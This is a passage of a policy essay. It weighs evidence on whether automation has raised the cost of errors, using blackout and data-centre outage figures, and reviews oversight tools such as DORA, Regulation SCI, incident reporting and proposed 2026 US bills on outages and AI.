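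A new record isn't good evidence of a change either. When a is 1, the largest blackout in 40 years will typically be four times the largest in ten, even if the grid stays the same. The blackout of August 2003, the worst in American history, cut off 61,800 MW. IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013) reports a calculation by Paul Hines and colleagues that a blackout with a 1 per cent chance each year would be three times as large as the one in 2003. If they are right, a blackout far larger than 2003's could happen without the grid having become any more dangerous. However, their estimate extrapolates well beyond any blackout yet recorded.

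Over a longer period, the worst possible blackout has certainly grown. When a power station served one town, its failure could black out only that town. The historian Cohn writes that the scale, scope and duration of blackouts have followed the growth of interconnected systems. Grids already covered much of North America by 1984, so a record that begins then omits most of this growth.

Megawatts are also a poor substitute for cost. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2008), in *Trends in the History of Large Blackouts in the United States*, point out that most past blackouts have no accurate estimate of their cost to society. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since estimated that major American outages cost an average of $67 billion a year over seven years, and $121 billion in 2024. Its researchers calculated these figures from outage records and a cost calculator, not from customers' accounts. The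 2024 hurricane season was also a bad one, and a single bad year can distort a seven-year record.

### Data centres and the cloud

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and advises their owners, surveys operators about outages every year. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report that the share of operators that had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years fell from 74 per cent in the 2020 survey to 50 per cent in 2025. Of those that had suffered one, 9 per cent in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025 called their worst outage serious or severe.

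Donnellan and colleagues also say that costs continue to rise slowly, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of major outages that cost more than $100,000 rose from 54 to 57 per cent in a year, while the share above $1 million stayed at 20 per cent. Fewer than 100 operators answered the question each year, so chance could easily explain the three-point rise. Inflation also pushes some outages over a fixed threshold.

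They attribute the rise mainly to the growing number of businesses that depend on a single data centre or group of data centres, which is close to Wiener's claim about reach. The survey isn't well suited to testing this explanation, because it covers operators' own costs, which probably leaves out most of what their customers lose, and it counts a data centre once whether it serves one company or a thousand.

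Uptime also collects outages from news reports and social media, and found 27 in 2016 and 122 in 2025. Donnellan and colleagues warn that the increase partly reflects greater media interest. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of outages rated severe fell from 12 to 7 per cent, while the share rated one level lower rose from 19 to 27 per cent, so it is unclear whether outages became more or less severe overall.

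Famous cases are even worse evidence. The estimated losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike update were nearly twelve times Knight Capital's loss in 2012, but the CrowdStrike estimate covers hundreds of companies rather than one, and people remember both cases because they were so expensive.

### The comparison with manual work

To tell whether automation has raised the cost of errors, researchers would need to know what errors would have cost if people had done the same work by hand. Even a perfect record of automated failures would not include that information.

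Suppose clerks pay 10,000 invoices a year and get 1 per cent of them wrong, at $50 a mistake, so their errors cost $5,000 a year. A program makes a tenth as many ordinary mistakes, costing $500 a year, but occasionally it pays every invoice twice, which costs $200,000 to put right. If this happens once in 50 years, the program's errors cost an average of $4,500 a year, slightly less than the clerks' errors. If it happens once in 20 years, the average is $10,500, more than twice the cost of the clerks' errors. The company can't tell from a few years' experience which rate is correct, and it will probably have stopped measuring clerks' mistakes once the program replaced them.

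The Airbus figures are the best available substitute, but they compare aircraft with more automation to aircraft with less, and all of them had pilots. In other industries, a manual version never existed. Human brokers could not have made Knight's 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Without automation there would have been far fewer trades, and so fewer errors, but also less of any benefit the trading brought.

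Failures that automation prevents are hard to count as well. Nearly one in five respondents to Uptime's 2026 survey reported no IT service outages in three years, nine percentage points more than in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues think automated failover may be part of the reason, and note that some disruptions may disappear inside distributed systems without being counted as outages. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents, most of them near misses, but leaves the near misses out of its published analysis. They would be useful here, because near misses that automation kept from becoming failures are the closest thing to a record of the losses it prevented.

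### Fewer failures and larger losses

Failures per unit of work can fall while the largest losses grow, as when many organisations replace their own systems with a shared one that rarely fails. Preventing small failures can also make large ones more likely. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a warning that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could ultimately increase the risk of large ones. Small blackouts lead engineers to strengthen the grid. If operators prevent them without adding capacity, demand can keep growing until the grid has little spare capacity anywhere. The paper also says little is known about whether new equipment near customers would change the distribution of blackout sizes.

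The figures clearly support Wiener's opponents on deaths per flight and partly support them on the frequency of data-centre outages. They don't show the enormous increase in the penalty for each error that Wiener predicted, but they don't rule it out either. In the example of the rare loss, suppose automation raised the large loss from 1,000 units to 10,000. The average would rise from 11 to 101 units a year, but 90% of ten-year records would look exactly as they had before.

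## Oversight of systems that depend on one another

The company that could have prevented a failure often pays for very little of it. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Two months later, it had cost CrowdStrike tens of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Menn's *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage*. If CrowdStrike lost $60 million, that was about 1 per cent of what the other companies lost.

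### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a software company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that would cost it $5 million and its customers $200 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would halve the chance. It would save the company an average of $50,000 a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But it would save the company and its customers $2.05 million between them, about twice its price. An owner gains from a safeguard only if

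cost < fall in the chance of failure × loss the owner bears

This company would have to bear $100 million of the $205 million loss before the safeguard paid for itself.

The company that caused the loss does bear some of it. Menn reports that CrowdStrike also lost billions in stock market value, and Delta later sued it. Customers could also pay for the safeguard themselves. If the software company has 1,000 customers, the safeguard would save each $2,000 a year and cost each $1,000. But a customer who refuses to pay gets the same protection as the rest, so many may refuse.

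Customers also can't pay to protect a system they don't know they use. A hospital may buy email from one company and telephone service from another so that it never loses both at once, without knowing that both companies rent servers in the same building. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents from different organisations, arguing that some gaps can't be closed by a single organisation or a voluntary group. Governments have several tools for trying to close them.

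### Mapping dependencies

A dependency map lists an organisation's services, what each needs to work, who supplies it, and whom those suppliers rely on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and the subcontractors behind its most important services.

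Supervisors can then compare the registers to find dangers that no bank had recognised. If 40 banks buy from 40 different software companies that all rent from one data centre, each bank's register lists the data centre once, but the supervisor can see that all 40 banks depend on it. This works only if each bank knows which data centre its supplier uses.

It helps much less with links that nobody knows about. In October 2025, AWS's data warehouse relied on northern Virginia because of a defect, and no register would have listed that link. A map may also show a link without showing what faults could spread through it. Duffy told senators that his department had expected the Arkansas site to have "limited to no impact on the national airspace", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The site was known to be connected to the network, but its managers had not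 considered what a faulty router there could send to everyone else.

### Stress tests and recovery exercises

In a stress test, an examiner assumes that something important has failed, then measures how long the organisation can manage without it and how long it takes to restore. The examiner does not have to predict the cause, so stress tests are among the more useful tools against unrecognised dangers. A hospital that can work for two days without email can do so whether the outage comes from an attack or a hidden defect.

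In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks to imagine that a cyberattack had got through all their defences and damaged their core databases. It required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery. The central bank concluded that banks generally had recovery plans but that many of the plans needed improvement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made regular testing compulsory for financial firms. No published comparison seems to show whether banks that do well in such tests lose less in real outages.

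A bank can also pass a recovery test on its own but recover too slowly when other banks fail at the same time. Suppose 50 banks share a supplier with ten repair teams, and each bank can restore its systems within eight hours of a team's arrival. Every bank passes if the examiner tests them one at a time. But if all 50 fail on the same morning, the last ten wait 32 hours for a team and recover after 40. Only a joint exercise would expose the shortage. An SEC rule called Regulation SCI requires something similar of American stock exchanges and clearing houses, which must test their backup arrangements with their members every year and coordinate the tests across the industry.

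### Duties on critical suppliers

DORA also gives European supervisors some authority over the technology companies that financial firms rely on. Their first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, covered 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A company that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors risks a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

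The recommendations are weaker. If a provider ignores one, national authorities can ultimately tell banks to stop using that provider, but the threat is hard to believe when hundreds of banks couldn't operate without it. CrowdStrike was not on the first list, although it was already clear that its software could disable a bank's computers. The law also protects only finance, while the Microsoft outage of November 2026 led hospitals to cancel operations. Microsoft had been on the list for a year by then, which is too short a time to judge the oversight.

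Britain has a similar law, which since 2023 has let the Treasury designate "critical third parties" to the financial system. Rules for these suppliers took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test itself against severe scenarios and rehearse with customers how it would respond to an incident. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, so the rules did not apply to any company.

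The United States has imposed duties of this kind on its stock markets for longer. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges to have enough capacity and a distant backup site that can resume trading by the next business day. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Brokers still have to follow the market access rule, though it did not help Knight Capital, where no program enforced the limit.

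The backup requirement guards against a well-known danger, the loss of a data centre, but it adds equipment that can itself fail. In January 2023, a manual error involving the New York Stock Exchange's disaster-recovery system made the exchange skip the opening auctions for many shares, and some prices swung wildly. Like Wiener's fail-safe devices, a rule that prescribes particular equipment protects against the dangers its drafters had in mind. The requirement to resume trading by the next business day depends less on their foresight, because it applies whatever stopped the trading.

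### Incident reporting

When a company reports a failure, others can be warned. Under DORA, a financial firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The firm must then send a fuller report within three days and a final one about a month later.

However, the firm itself classifies the incident and has reasons to call it minor. In May 2024 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to pay $10 million because its subsidiaries had not promptly told the SEC about a 2021 intrusion into their network. The owner's staff had spent four days deciding that the intrusion was minor.

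Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI model had caused the ground stop, its developer could have argued that the disruption wasn't irreversible because the network was running again within hours.

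The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, has a similar gap. It would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days but would exempt incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside such a test.

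Reporting rules that cover only serious incidents leave out near misses, which are the most likely to reveal a danger nobody has recognised. If L3Harris had reported why its installation failed on 21 October, somebody might have tested the fibre line before the technician returned. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976.

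Senator Mark Warner thinks new rules would have given the public notice of the November outages. "If you'd had a rule-based system in place, we would have warned people," he said in WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). This is plausible for outages caused by hurried patching. But Microsoft could not have reported a defect it didn't know about, and in WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* the senator attributes the ground stop to physical upgrades. Notices for every patch might also become easy to ignore, like the 97 e-mails at Knight Capital.

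### Independent investigation

After a first failure, an investigation can warn other organisations about a danger that one organisation had not recognised. The investigator has to be independent because the parties involved usually have a stake in the findings. In a conference call before Thanksgiving, the companies involved in the ground stop seemed to blame one another, and officials felt they weren't getting straight answers, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carried. The FAA isn't neutral either, since it helps test new equipment and supervises the contractor. Duffy's request to the inspector general therefore covers both L3Harris and the FAA.

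Earlier findings about weak monitoring do not seem to have led to lasting fixes. After the 2009 outage on the same contractor's network, an FAA panel criticised how Harris maintained and monitored it, according to Bloomberg's *L3Harris Finds Itself Back in the Spotlight After ATC Meltdown*. In 2026, Duffy said L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas were not adequately equipped to watch for problems, and Cisco said in a post-mortem that slow detection had prolonged the trouble. Cisco has an interest in that conclusion because it made the routers that were overwhelmed.

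The inspector general had also opened an audit in July 2025, after controllers handling Newark's flights twice lost radar and communications for 90 seconds. Skores (2025) reports in *Thousands of flights were delayed at Newark Airport* that the audit was to examine redundancy, among other things. A third inquiry into the same network will do little good unless someone is publicly accountable for each recommendation. MeriTalk reports that Duffy has suggested hiring an outside company, such as AT&T or Verizon, to help monitor L3Harris. That could help detect faults sooner, but it would also add another company to a network whose suppliers already dispute who was responsible.

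On 18 November, Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in Congress. It would create a permanent board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to investigate major cyber incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board could not make rules or assign legal liability. Those limits might encourage companies to talk. Marcus Rogers, who runs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, told the Los Angeles Times that fear of shareholder lawsuits may be one reason companies were saying so little.

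DHS had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, from 2022 until the department dismissed its members in January 2025. The new board would need a majority vote to open each investigation. It is unclear whether a failure caused by a badly installed router, with no attacker involved, would count as a cyber incident.

### The political response to November 2026

The Trump administration maintains that the outages did not reveal a wider problem. At a House hearing on 18 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he had seen nothing to indicate that they were related, and Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to "maintenance and technical changes" (CBS News, *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*). Mullin called the safe landing of aircraft during the ground stop "a great success" (Gooding, 2026,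 *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He suggested that companies warn customers before large patches, but told the committee, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it" (The Vanguard USA).

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked the administration to form a team of intelligence professionals to challenge its explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. Representative Delia Ramirez blamed the administration for weakening CISA through layoffs, according to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026). *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reported that Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised investigations. In Connecticut, two state senators have asked utilities to testify next year about how they would handle an outage,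 according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026).

The case for new duties doesn't depend on the outages being connected. The administration is probably right that no attacker connected them, and nobody has shown a shared fault behind them, but Microsoft's outage and the ground stop would each have imposed large losses on outsiders even if they had happened ten years apart. Rogers adds that if a small human error can cause this much damage, a deliberate attack could cause more.

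Congress has several relevant bills, though some were written in response to AI systems that broke into computers rather than to the outages. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the four bills from 18 November, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act.

| Bill | Introduced in 2026 | Main provision |
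|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | DHS could order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or stop |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | The National Security Agency would review powerful models before release |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | 18 November | A board would investigate major cyber incidents |
| AI INSIGHT Act | 18 November | Federal agencies would identify, restrict and monitor AI agents on their networks |
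| SECURE IT Act | 18 November | The law would confirm DHS's existing role in protecting the IT sector |
| BRIDGE AI Act | 18 November | CISA would try out a scheme to recruit AI specialists |

The SECURE IT Act's sponsor cited the Outlook outage, but his bill would mostly write into law a job the department already does. As the reports describe them, none of the six proposals would make companies map their dependencies or rehearse recovery with their customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans also complain that agencies aren't enforcing existing laws. Knight Capital's experience lends some support to that complaint. A House subcommittee scheduled a further hearing for 10 December on the country's readiness for a major AI incident (House Homeland Security Committee, *Not If, But When*).

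### Slowing deployment

After the ground stop, the FAA suspended further installations of the new routers (Travel Noire, 2026). This gave engineers time to understand the fault, but some sites will have to keep their old equipment longer. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" similarly proposes slower AI deployment so that understanding can keep up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since joined Elon Musk in calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026).

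Delay can help against unrecognised dangers because nobody has to identify the danger first. It works only if people use the system in the meantime, on a scale small enough that a failure does little harm. People will find few of the faults in a model that sits unused for six months. Small-scale use will still miss some faults, like Microsoft's, that appear only at full scale.

The main objection to trial periods, which Wildavsky made about medical devices, is that people lose the benefits while they wait. Suppose an AI tool would bring its users $10 million a month, and has a 4 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost $1 billion once everyone relied on it. If a three-month trial would expose half of such flaws, it would avoid an average loss of $20 million but give up nearly $30 million in benefits. The trial is worthwhile only if the flaw would cost more than about $1.5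 billion. Losses of that size are plausible for systems that many others depend on, but not for most software.

The other objection to waiting is that a company that waits alone loses sales to its rivals, as in Critch's story, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. A rule for every company would solve this within one country but not between countries. Delay can also put defenders behind attackers. In a letter to Clayton on 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for strong security standards for AI agents and faster deployment of AI tools that defend against attacks.

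The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible extension of another 30. President Trump's executive order of 2 June made such access voluntary. Under the Act, reviewers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They could approve a model that passed those checks but made the same mistake in every company that used it.
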